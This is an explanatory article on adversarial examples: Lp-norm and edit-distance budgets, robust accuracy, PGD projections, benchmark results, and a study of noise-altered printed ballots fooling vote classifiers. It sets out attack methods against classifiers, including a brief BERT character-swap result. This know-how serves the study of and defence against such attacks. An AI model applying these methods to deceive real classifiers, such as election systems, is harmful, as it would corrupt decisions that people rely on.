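# Norm and Edit-Distance Limits on Adversarial Changes to Numerical and Text Inputs

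## Why attacks on models are given a limit

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model, made so that the model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an *adversarial example*. The attacker does not change the model, whose parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) were already set in training. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this evasion and distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model. Most studies of evasion limit how far the altered input may be from the original.

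The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which used a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet recognised correctly. The paper shifted the numbers in the image up or down by .007, which on GoogLeNet's scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store. A person can't see the difference, but GoogLeNet's classification changed from "panda" to "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints both images.

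Some malware finds its operators through domain names that a program generates in bulk, so defenders train classifiers to tell these names from ordinary ones. *URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) attacked one such classifier, which was 93% accurate on unaltered names, by inserting, deleting and substituting letters and digits. Changing lfjx.com to lfjz.com, for example, is one edit. With at most three edits per name, the most thorough search fooled the classifier on 85% of 2,000 names, and the successful attacks needed 1.24 edits on average. Random edits fooled it on 23%.

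### The parts of an attack

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ is its correct label, $f$ is the model and $x'$ is the altered input. The *perturbation* is the change from $x$ to $x'$. For numerical inputs, it is a list of numbers $\delta$, with $x' = x + \delta$. Subtraction is not defined for strings, so for text the perturbation is a list of edits.

A distance $D(x, x')$ measures how big the change is. For images it is usually an Lp norm of $\delta$, for strings an edit distance. The *budget* is the largest distance the attacker may use, written $\varepsilon$ for a norm and $k$ for a number of edits, and the *allowed set* is everything within it:

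$$A(x) = \{\,x' : D(x, x') \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

Other rules can shrink this set further, for instance that every pixel must stay between 0 and 1.

The attacker also needs a way to tell a promising change from a useless one, and borrows it from training. The loss $L(f(x'), y)$ is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Training holds the inputs fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. An attack, as the lecture notes of Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, put it, holds the parameters fixed and searches over inputs to raise it:

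$$\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(f(x'), y)$$

An attacker who wants one particular wrong label $t$ minimises $L(f(x'), t)$ instead.

A model's loss is usually higher when its answer is wrong, but not always. Suppose there are three labels, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct one. A model that gives the correct label 40% and each of the others 30% is right, with a loss of 0.92. A model that gives the correct label 45% and another label 55% is wrong, even though its loss is lower, at 0.80. Attackers therefore check the predicted label as well as the loss.

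Definitions of an adversarial example differ on whether the change must be small. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example by its purpose, as an input designed to force an error. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) requires in its definition that the perturbation be small and the input look natural. The first definition is wider and more useful here, because it leaves the limit as a separate choice that can be debated.

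### What goes wrong without a limit

An attacker with no limit could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The model would correctly output "dog", but the formula above measures its loss against "cat", so the loss would be very large and the attack would count as a success.

The formula uses $y$, the label of the original input, and nobody relabels the altered input. The formula makes sense only if $y$ is still the right answer for everything in the allowed set, and the limit is there to make that plausible. Text has the same problem. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "this was a good movie", where changing "good" to "bad" should change a sentiment classifier's output.

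Carlini and colleagues explicitly assume that small changes under the chosen distance do not alter the true class. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that because an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white, a classifier should not react to differences smaller than that. This justifies only very tight budgets. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same paper used a budget of .25, a quarter of the whole range. It argued that this was acceptable because MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, and people still read the digits without difficulty. The common budget of 8/255 for small colour photographs is eight of the file format's steps, so it also relies on a judgement about what people can still recognise.

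With text, the choice of distance matters more. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the distance determines which changes count as small. A paraphrase can be many edits away from a sentence and still mean the same thing, while changing a single word can change the task. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave language models slightly altered programming problems and found that replacing "characters" with "phonemes" still produced the solution to the original problem, even though the altered problem needed a different one.

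A stated limit also makes claims about robustness testable. Without one, researchers who say their classifier resists attack could rule out each successful attack afterwards, while an attacker could refute any such claim, perhaps by flipping bits in the model's own weights. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to state the distance measure and budget for each defence, and ask attackers to respect them. If researchers claim that a defence withstands perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 1.5, an adversarial example outside that limit may be worth publishing, but it does not refute their claim.

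The same paper gives malware as an exception, since the altered program need not stay close to the original. An attacker may change it a great deal, as long as it still does its damage and the detector misses it. The restriction is on what the program does.

### Worst input or smallest change

So far the budget has come first: fix $\varepsilon$, then find the worst input within it. One can also turn the problem round and ask for the smallest change that causes an error:

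$$\min_{x'} D(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ne y$$

*DeepFool* (2015), which introduced a well-known image attack, defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change to an input that changes the label the model assigns.

Let $r(x)$ be the smallest distance from $x$ at which an error exists. A perfect attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ succeeds on $x$ exactly when $r(x) \le \varepsilon$, so knowing the smallest distance for each input gives the result for every budget. For example, if three images have smallest distances of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20, the attacker succeeds on one with a budget of 0.02 and on two with a budget of 0.05. Real attacks are imperfect, so the distance they find is only an upper limit on $r(x)$, and a closer error may exist.

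Carlini and colleagues describe scoring a model over a whole dataset by either the average worst loss within a budget or the average (or median) smallest distance that causes an error. The average distance can make a model look more robust than it is. For the three images above, the average is 0.08, but the model fails on one of them at 0.01.

The fixed-budget form has the advantage that it slots into training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the defender's task as

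$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $S$ for the perturbations within the budget. The inner maximum is the attack. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the model trains on the attacker's inputs. People call this adversarial training.

### Robust accuracy

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack within a given budget. Accuracy without any attack is clean accuracy. For $n$ test inputs, the ideal version of robust accuracy is

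$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\, f(x') = y_i \ \text{for every } x' \in A(x_i) \,\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it holds and 0 if it does not. An input that the model gets wrong without any help counts as a failure too, since the original is itself in the allowed set.

It is hard to show that a model withstands every change within the limit, and random sampling is not enough. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for one. Attackers can also miss failures, so a published robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, and it means little unless the limit and the attacks used are reported with it.

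In early MNIST experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples at a budget of .25, and adversarial training cut this to 17.9%. The test used a single-step attack, so a stronger search might well have found more errors and put robust accuracy below the roughly 82% these figures imply. Researchers now usually run AutoAttack, a set of attacks that *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes as widely considered the most reliable test.

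Robust accuracy is still modest. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where attacks may change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The models' clean accuracy ranges from 82% to 94%, and their robust accuracy from 27% to 64%. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy on the same photographs against the attacks known at the time. NIST still lists the design of models that are both robust and accurate as an open problem.

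### Objects and feature vectors

Many models receive only numbers computed from the input an attacker would change. Eykholt and colleagues call the unprocessed input the *object* and the list of numbers given to the model the *feature vector*. In their domain-name example, the object is the string lfjx.com and the feature vector holds 20 numbers. For an image, the two are almost the same because the object is already an array of numbers.

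A pixel is a number on a fine scale, so an attacker can raise it by 1/255 and still have a valid, nearly identical picture. But characters come from a finite alphabet with nothing partway between "x" and "y", so the smallest edit to a text inserts, deletes or replaces a whole character.

An attacker can instead alter the feature vector, which is numerical, but must then find an object that produces the altered numbers, and there may not be one. Eykholt and colleagues tried this on the domain names. They used a standard image attack to choose a target feature vector, then searched for a name whose features moved towards it. The success rate of their most thorough search fell from 85% to 56%, and the time per name rose from about a third of a second to almost 23 seconds. They attributed the drop in success to targets that no real name could match.

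Defenders face the same problem. After ordinary training, the domain-name classifier was 19% accurate on adversarial names. Adversarial training on altered feature vectors raised this to 29% but lowered accuracy on ordinary names by ten points. Training on altered names raised accuracy on adversarial names to 45%, with no loss on ordinary names.

### Early history

The definitions from these early experiments are still in use, though the models are long obsolete. NIST traces evasion attacks back to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which posed the problem of finding the smallest change to an image that makes a network give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. In one demonstration, barely visible changes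 to a series of different pictures made the network label all of them "ostrich".

Small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can cause errors that larger random noise does not. In one experiment, a small network that had classified all its training digits correctly got every one wrong after chosen perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors.

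Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation the following year. If a model multiplies each of $n$ pixels by a weight and adds up the results, moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.5 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the total rises by 3.92, although each pixel moves by only 0.01. They argued that deep networks behave enough like this model for the same method to work, and used it to develop the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs only one gradient calculation.

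Attacks on text followed in 2017 and 2018. NIST credits Jia and Liang with the pioneering method, and other groups showed that dots between letters could cause errors in a toxicity filter and that keyboard typos could do the same in machine translation. Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced an explicit limit, allowing their attack to change at most 10% of the characters in a news item. In one item, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% in "Sci/Tech". They also barred any edit that produced another word in the vocabulary, since such an edit is more likely to change the meaning. When they tested human readers, median accuracy was 87.49% on the original items and 85.71% on the altered ones. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) reported that one character swap per sentence, at a position the attacker chose, reduced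 the language model BERT's accuracy on sentiment classification from 90.3% to 64.1%.

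## What each Lp norm allows

For a perturbation $\delta$ with entries $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ and any $p$ of at least 1, the Lp norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p \right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ the norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values, and with $p = 2$ it is ordinary straight-line distance. Raising $p$ further gives large entries more weight, and the limit is L∞, the largest absolute value of any entry. L0 is the number of nonzero entries.

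For a grey image of four pixels, the perturbation $\delta = (0.03, -0.04, 0, 0.12)$ has three non-zero entries, so its L0 norm is 3. Its L1 norm is 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.19. Its L2 norm is the square root of 0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0.0144, which is 0.13, and its L∞ norm is 0.12.

L0 is called a norm by custom, but it isn't a true one. Doubling a perturbation must double any true norm. Doubling the example perturbation raises L1 to 0.38, L2 to 0.26 and L∞ to 0.24, but L0 stays at 3 because the same three entries change.

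An L0 budget of $k$ lets the attacker change any $k$ entries of the image, and no others, to any values that satisfy the box constraint (each number stays in its valid range, here 0 to 1). A colour pixel holds three numbers, so a paper using L0 has to state whether $k$ counts numbers or pixels.

An L1 limit caps the total change across all entries, and the attacker can divide that total freely. Changing one entry by 0.5 uses as much of the limit as changing ten entries by 0.05 each. The L2 norm squares each change before adding them up, so large changes count for disproportionately more, and changing one entry by 0.5 uses as much of the limit as changing a hundred entries by 0.05 each. An L∞ limit caps the change to each entry separately, no matter how many entries change, so the attacker might as well change them all.

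### How the norms limit one another

For any list of $n$ numbers,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_2 \le n\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The bound on L2 by L∞, for example, holds because the sum of $n$ squares is at most $n$ times the largest square. The bounds containing $n$ become equalities when every entry has the same size. The three norms are equal when only one entry is non-zero.

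A photograph in CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55.4. Suppose an attacker moves every number by the full 8/255, or 0.0314. The perturbation then has an L2 norm of about 1.74 and an L1 norm of about 96. Researchers who test CIFAR-10 under L2 or L1 use much smaller budgets than these. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, give the reference budgets as 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, they give 4/255, 3.0 and 40. With ImageNet photographs at the usual 224 × 224 pixels, the comparison looks like this:

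| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per image | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Customary L∞ budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Largest L2 norm within that L∞ budget | 1.74 | 6.09 |
| Customary L2 budget | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Largest L1 norm within that L∞ budget | 96 | 2,361 |
| Customary L1 budget | 12 | 40 |

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, uses the same L∞ budgets for both datasets and the same L2 budget for CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* counts 98 models on its CIFAR-10 list for L∞ and 20 on its list for L2. RobustBench has no L2 list for ImageNet and no L1 or L0 list for either dataset. The 8/255 budget was still standard in late 2026, when *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) used it for all its main experiments.

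None of the three allowed sets on CIFAR-10 contains another. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one number by 0.5, sixteen times the L∞ limit. If the attacker spreads that budget evenly, each number changes by only 0.009, a little over two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit file. An L1 budget of 12 can turn four black pixels white or change every number by just under one step. On ImageNet, an evenly spread L1 budget changes each number by about a fifteenth of a step, which is too small for an 8-bit file to store.

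### The worst perturbation of a linear model

Which changes an attacker picks from an allowed set depends on the model, and the simplest case is one where the loss changes in a straight line with the input. Let $g$ be the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss rises as each input number rises. Then

$$L(x + \delta) = L(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \delta_i$$

For a neural network this is only an approximation, and a good one only for small $\delta$.

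Under an L∞ budget, each term $g_i \delta_i$ is at most $\varepsilon |g_i|$. The attacker reaches that maximum in every term by setting $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, which is the step the fast gradient sign method takes. Every entry moves by the full $\varepsilon$, and only the direction depends on the gradient. The loss rises by $\varepsilon \sum |g_i|$, which is $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated the same rise as $\varepsilon m n$, because $n$ weights of average size $m$ have an L1 norm of $mn$.

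Under an L1 budget, $\sum |\delta_i|$ is at most $\varepsilon$, so the sum $\sum g_i \delta_i$ is at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest $|g_i|$. The attacker reaches this bound by using the entire budget on the entry with the steepest gradient. The loss then rises by $\varepsilon$ times the L∞ norm of the gradient.

Under L2 the best perturbation points along the gradient itself, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the rise is $\varepsilon$ times the gradient's L2 norm. Hölder's inequality covers every $p$ from 1 to ∞:

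$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \delta_i = \varepsilon \|g\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

Mathematicians call Lq the dual norm of Lp. For $p$ strictly between 1 and ∞, the maximising $\delta_i$ has the sign of $g_i$ and a size proportional to $|g_i|^{q-1}$. With a gradient of $(6, -3, 2)$ and a budget of 0.1, the results are:

| Norm | Worst perturbation | Rise in loss |
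|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 1.10 |
| L2 | (0.086, −0.043, 0.029) | 0.70 |
| L1.5 | (0.090, −0.023, 0.010) | 0.63 |
| L1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.60 |

The box constraint changes these answers when a number is already near the end of its range. If the first input number is 0.95 and the others are 0.5, the L1 attacker can raise the first by only 0.05. The attacker applies the remaining 0.05 to the number with the next steepest gradient, and the loss rises by 0.45 instead of 0.60. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) describes an algorithm that solves the linear problem with the box constraint for any $p$ above 1. It limits each number's change to the room left in its range and divides the rest of the budget according to the gradient.

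The formula also gives a rough idea of which customary budget is the most dangerous. Suppose $k$ of an image's numbers have gradient entries of size $m$, the rest have none, and the $k$ numbers can change as much as the attack requires. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ attacker then raises the loss by $0.0314\,km$, the L2 attacker by $0.5\sqrt{k}\,m$ and the L1 attacker by $12m$. In that order, the rises are about $96m$, $28m$ and $12m$ if all 3,072 numbers matter equally, and $0.9m$, $2.7m$ and $12m$ if only 30 matter. The L1 attacker raises the loss the most when $k$ is below about 380, and the L∞ attacker does when $k$ is above that, so the L2 attacker is never the strongest.

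With the ImageNet budgets, by contrast, L2 allows the most damage whenever $k$ is between about 180 and 36,600, which is a large part of the possible range.

Real networks are not linear, but the measurements by Scionis and colleagues fit this calculation surprisingly well. They attacked 20 CIFAR-10 defences and 10 ImageNet defences, using 1,000 images for each. At the usual budgets, L2 was the most damaging norm for all ten ImageNet defences but never the single most damaging norm on CIFAR-10. So it makes little sense to call attacks under one norm stronger than attacks under another without giving the budgets.

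### One defence under several norms

Most defences in these comparisons come from adversarial training, and whoever trains the model has to choose a norm for the attack. This choice has a large effect. These are robust accuracies, in per cent, for five of the CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested:

| Norm used in training | Under L1, budget 12 | Under L2, budget 0.5 | Under L∞, budget 8/255 |
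|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (ResNet-18) | 4.4 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| L2 (ResNet-18) | 43.6 | 77.1 | 44.0 |
| L1 | 51.7 | 62.2 | 35.7 |
| L1, L2 and L∞ together | 40.3 | 58.9 | 36.0 |
| L0 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 0.0 |

The two ResNet-18 models are the most directly comparable because they have the same architecture and come from the same research group. Training against L2 instead of L∞ lowers accuracy by 13 points under L∞ and raises it by 12 points under L2 and 39 under L1.

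The linear calculation suggests why training against L∞ gives so little protection under L1. To first order, an L∞ attack gains $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the sizes of the gradient's entries, so the training pushes that sum down. It doesn't separately limit the largest entry, which an L1 attacker uses, so a model can have a small sum and still depend heavily on a few pixels.

Training against L0 attacks also leaves a model vulnerable to other kinds of attack. The L0-trained model in the table was the most robust of the 20 under L0 attacks, but small changes spread over the whole image defeat it almost every time.

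Two models with similar robust accuracy under one norm can also differ widely under another. For example, two ImageNet models trained against L∞ score 45.3% and 46.1% under L∞, but 8.1% and 36.1% under L1, and 4.8% and 25.6% under L2.

The norm and budget also affect how much accuracy a defended model loses on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* compared defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss was 3.5 points for the CIFAR-10 models on the L2 list and 7.6 points for those on the L∞ list. The lists contain different models, so the gap may not be entirely due to the norm, but *VanillaBench* also describes an L2 budget of 0.5 as the weaker threat.

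### Values of p between 1 and 2

The value of $p$ need not be a whole number. Duhme and colleagues attacked nine image classifiers on four datasets with $p$ running from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05, to see how the perturbations' appearance changes. A given $\varepsilon$ allows different changes for each $p$, so they set the budget separately for every combination of model, dataset and $p$, at the point where accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. This made the attacks about equally effective.

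They measured how sparse each perturbation was (whether a few entries account for most of it) and how smooth it was (whether neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts). One of their two sparsity measures, the Hoyer measure, uses the ratio of two norms:

$$\frac{\sqrt{n} - \|\delta\|_1 / \|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

The sparsity measure is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one is non-zero. The four-pixel perturbation at the start of this section scores 0.54. Two of the three smoothness measures are based on how much a perturbation changes when blurred, since blurring changes a smooth pattern very little.

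Smoothness rose with $p$ up to about 1.4 and then levelled off. Sparsity peaked near 1.3 and fell fastest between 1.4 and 1.8. The best compromise between the two was usually between 1.3 and 1.5, with convolutional networks clustering around 1.3 and transformers mostly somewhat higher. Duhme and colleagues conclude that the usual choices, $p = 1$ and $p = 2$, are rarely the best for an attacker who wants a perturbation that is both sparse and smooth.

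The peak at 1.3 is odd, because $p = 1$ gives the sparsest perturbation in the linear calculation. Duhme and colleagues attribute it mainly to their software, since they had to use one algorithm at exactly $p = 1$ and another above it. At $p = 1.01$, where the limit is almost the same, the second algorithm changed fewer pixels on most models than the first did at $p = 1$. The paper is inconsistent on this point, as one sentence describes the $p = 1$ algorithm's attacks as sparser. The study is therefore weak evidence that L1 itself is a poor way to get sparse perturbations.

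The model matters as well as the norm. After adversarial training with values of $p$ drawn at random between 1 and 2, attacks with $p$ near 1 had to alter a large share of the pixels to succeed, and nearly all of them on transformers. An L1 limit favors sparse changes, but changing a few pixels may not be enough to fool a given model. Duhme and colleagues assume that sparse and smooth changes are harder to see, but they did not test this on people.

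### Printed ballots

In the attacks so far, the model receives the altered numbers directly. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) studied altered images that are printed and scanned before they reach the model. Their classifiers decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. The hypothetical attacker has compromised a ballot printer and adds faint noise to bubbles, for instance so that the classifier reads a blank one as a vote.

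They ran six attacks on four classifiers. Four of the attacks each used a single limit (L∞, L2, L1 or L0), and the other two combined an L0 limit with further control over how much each pixel changes. They tried each attack at six budgets on 1,000 bubbles, half of them blank, and printed the resulting 144,000 examples. Six election-security experts looked at the printed bubbles and voted on which budgets were too small to notice. The experts chose 16/255 for L∞, 2 for L2, 20 for L1 and a single pixel for L0.

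A bubble image has 2,000 numbers, so a change limited only by the L∞ budget could have an L2 norm as high as 2.8 and an L1 norm as high as 125. As with CIFAR-10, the L2 and L1 budgets are well below these values.

These are the classifiers' accuracies in per cent, with the result on the digital file before the arrow and the result after printing and scanning behind it:

| Classifier | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Unaltered, printed |
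|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 50.0 → 58.3 | 50.0 → 55.2 | 50.0 → 60.3 | 97.7 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0 → 100.0 | 0.0 → 94.6 | 50.0 → 70.8 | 97.2 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.0 → 100.0 | 0.0 → 98.9 | 0.0 → 97.1 | 97.6 |
| CaiT | 50.0 → 54.0 | 49.8 → 50.3 | 49.9 → 50.1 | 99.4 |

An attacker trying to add votes can succeed completely even if the classifier's accuracy falls only to 50%. Kamal and colleagues found that an attack often made a classifier label every blank bubble as filled while it still labeled the filled ones correctly.

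On the digital files, L2 and L∞ attacks reduced accuracy the most overall. In print, L1 gave the lowest accuracy on three classifiers and L2 on the SVM, the simplest of the four. Kamal and colleagues conclude that digital tests can't determine which attack is most dangerous to a voting system. The table supports that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence that L1 is the best norm for printed attacks. L1 has a wide lead only on VGG-16. Its lead on CaiT is 0.2 points, and on ResNet-20 it leaves accuracy within half a point of the figure for unaltered bubbles, so printing had effectively disabled every attack.

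The L0 attack failed almost completely, and all four classifiers scored 100% in print. The budget the experts chose limited the attack to changing one pixel in 2,000. Larger L0 budgets might work better but leave visible specks.

Kamal and colleagues also found that the best attacks were not the ones whose noise printing preserved most faithfully. By two of the three measures they used, printing preserved L0 noise best.

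### Robust accuracy as a curve

A single robust accuracy describes a model at one budget. Plotting it against every budget gives what Scionis and colleagues call a robustness–perturbation curve:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \text{share of test inputs with } r(x) > \varepsilon$$

Here $r(x)$ is again the smallest distance from $x$ at which the model makes an error. In the earlier example, the three images have smallest distances of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20, so the curve starts at 100% and drops to 67% at a budget of 0.01, 33% at 0.03 and zero at 0.20.

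Attacks can only find an upper limit on each distance, so a measured curve lies on or above the true one and can only move down as the search continues. Scionis and colleagues point out that this can save work, because if a quick search already puts a new defence below an established one at every budget, a longer search can't reverse the result.

Two models' curves can cross, so the better model depends on the budget. The study included one CIFAR-10 defence trained against L∞ and another trained against L1, L2 and L∞ together. At the customary L2 budget of 0.5, the L∞-trained defence leads by 70.3% to 58.9%, but at larger L2 budgets the other defence leads.

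Scionis and colleagues ranked the defences at ten budgets, using the standard AutoAttack tests, to see how common such changes are. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places. Under L∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two places.

Some of these changes in ranking are unavoidable, because at a budget close to zero the ranking depends on clean accuracy, which often trades off against robustness. Under L∞, the study found only one pair of curves that cross beyond the customary budget, so most of the changes under that norm probably happen at smaller budgets. These changes still matter to anyone who expects smaller perturbations than the benchmark assumes.

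Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences by the area under the whole curve. They compare each area with that of a hypothetical best defence, which for each image matches the real model that withstood the largest perturbation. The leading L∞ defence on CIFAR-10 scores 87.7% under L∞ but ranks 13th of 20 under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2.

Using the area avoids picking a single budget, but it counts every budget up to the one at which the imaginary best defence fails on its last image. At the largest of these budgets, the altered image may no longer fit its original label, so a model can gain credit for keeping an answer that a person would no longer give. The score also depends on which defences are compared, since adding a strong one lowers the scores of the others.

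The attack budget used during training also affects how a model learns. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer that receives an image as a set of patches, where one patch carries the information about the class and the others are noise. The attacker has a separate budget for each patch. With a small training budget, the model learns much as it would without attacks. With a moderate one, its attention mechanism, which should learn to pick out the informative patch, hardly trains, and the model behaves like a linear one. It can still be accurate and robust, though it learns more slowly. The proved upper bound on its error under attack gets weaker as the budget approaches the L2 norm of the class information, at which point an attacker could erase that information.

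### Robust accuracy at the standard budgets

In April 2026, the top-ranked model on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. It had trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. An ordinary model on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. A chart caption in *VanillaBench* gives 64% as the top of the range for robust accuracy, but the paper's text and RobustBench both give higher figures.

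A model's score depends on the attack used to test it. The second-ranked model on RobustBench scores 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would put it first, but only 73.10% against an attack adapted to its design. RobustBench ranks by the lower score. Another entry falls from 71.28% to 64.20% under an adapted attack.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy against AutoAttack for a large transformer trained partly on synthetic images. RobustBench does not list that model, so the top figure is about 74% or 75%, depending on how much weight one gives to AutoAttack alone. Small models trained with little compute do much worse. A ResNet-18 in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reached 50.45%.

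With an L2 budget of 0.5 on the same photographs, Wu and colleagues reported 86.06%, against 84.97% for the best model then on RobustBench. CIFAR-100 is much harder, with a hundred classes instead of ten. Under L∞ at 8/255, the transformer scored 44.07% on it, against 42.66% for the leading RobustBench entry.

L1 has no comparable leaderboard. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 defences, and the best reached 51.7% at the usual L1 budget of 12. On ImageNet, the best of the ten they tested reached 54.1% under L∞ at a budget of 4/255, 40.7% under L1 at 40 and 31.3% under L2 at 3.0.

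## Keeping numbers within a norm limit

The worst perturbations above assume that the loss is linear, which is true of a neural network's loss only over short distances. Attackers therefore take many short steps and compute a new gradient after each one. Together, these steps eventually push the perturbation past the norm limit or a pixel past its maximum value. Most attacks then use *projection*, which replaces a point outside a set with the nearest point inside it.

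### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack of this kind is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry and colleagues used for their adversarial training. The perturbations it may use form the set

$$S = \{\,\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ 0 \le x_i + \delta_i \le 1 \ \text{for every } i\,\}$$

The attack runs as follows:

1. Start from $\delta = 0$ or from a random point in $S$.
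2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at $x + \delta$.
3. Take a step of size $\alpha$ to reach a proposal $a = \delta + \alpha\, s(g)$, where $s$ turns the gradient into a direction.
4. Replace $a$ by the nearest point in $S$, which becomes the new $\delta$.
5. Go back to the second step, until the model makes an error or the steps run out.

"Nearest" means nearest in straight-line distance, even when the limit uses another norm. The name "gradient descent" is a little confusing because the attack increases the loss, by descending the negative of the loss.

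The usual step directions are the sign of the gradient under L∞ and the gradient divided by its length under L2, which are the best directions for a linear loss. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) uses the sign under L2 too. The limit still holds because projection brings the changed input back within it after any step.

The loss can have many separate peaks within $S$, and a run of PGD climbs only one of them. Mądry and colleagues therefore restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended far apart, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence was for L∞, where the projection is easy to get right.

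### The four projections

Without the box constraint, the nearest point within each budget is:

| Norm | Projection of the proposal $a$ |
|---|---|
| L∞ | Clip each entry: $\delta_i = \max(-\varepsilon, \min(\varepsilon, a_i))$ |
| L2 | Rescale the whole list: $\delta = a \cdot \min(1, \varepsilon / \lVert a \rVert_2)$ |
| L1 | Subtract a threshold from every magnitude: $\delta_i = \mathrm{sign}(a_i)\max(\lvert a_i \rvert - \lambda, 0)$ |
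| L0 | Keep the $k$ entries with the largest magnitudes and set the rest to zero |

The L1 threshold $\lambda$ is zero if the proposal is already within the limit. Otherwise, it is the value that makes the remaining magnitudes add up to exactly $\varepsilon$. Entries with magnitudes smaller than $\lambda$ become zero, and the rest shrink by $\lambda$. These all shrink equally because a cut of 0.01 to any of them lowers the L1 norm by the same amount, and equal cuts move the point the shortest distance.

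An L∞ budget of 0.2 reduces the proposed change $(0.6, -0.3, 0.1)$ to $(0.2, -0.2, 0.1)$. An L2 budget of 0.5 reduces the same proposal to about $(0.44, -0.22, 0.07)$. With an L1 budget of 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 and the result is $(0.4, -0.1, 0)$. An L0 budget of one entry leaves $(0.6, 0, 0)$.

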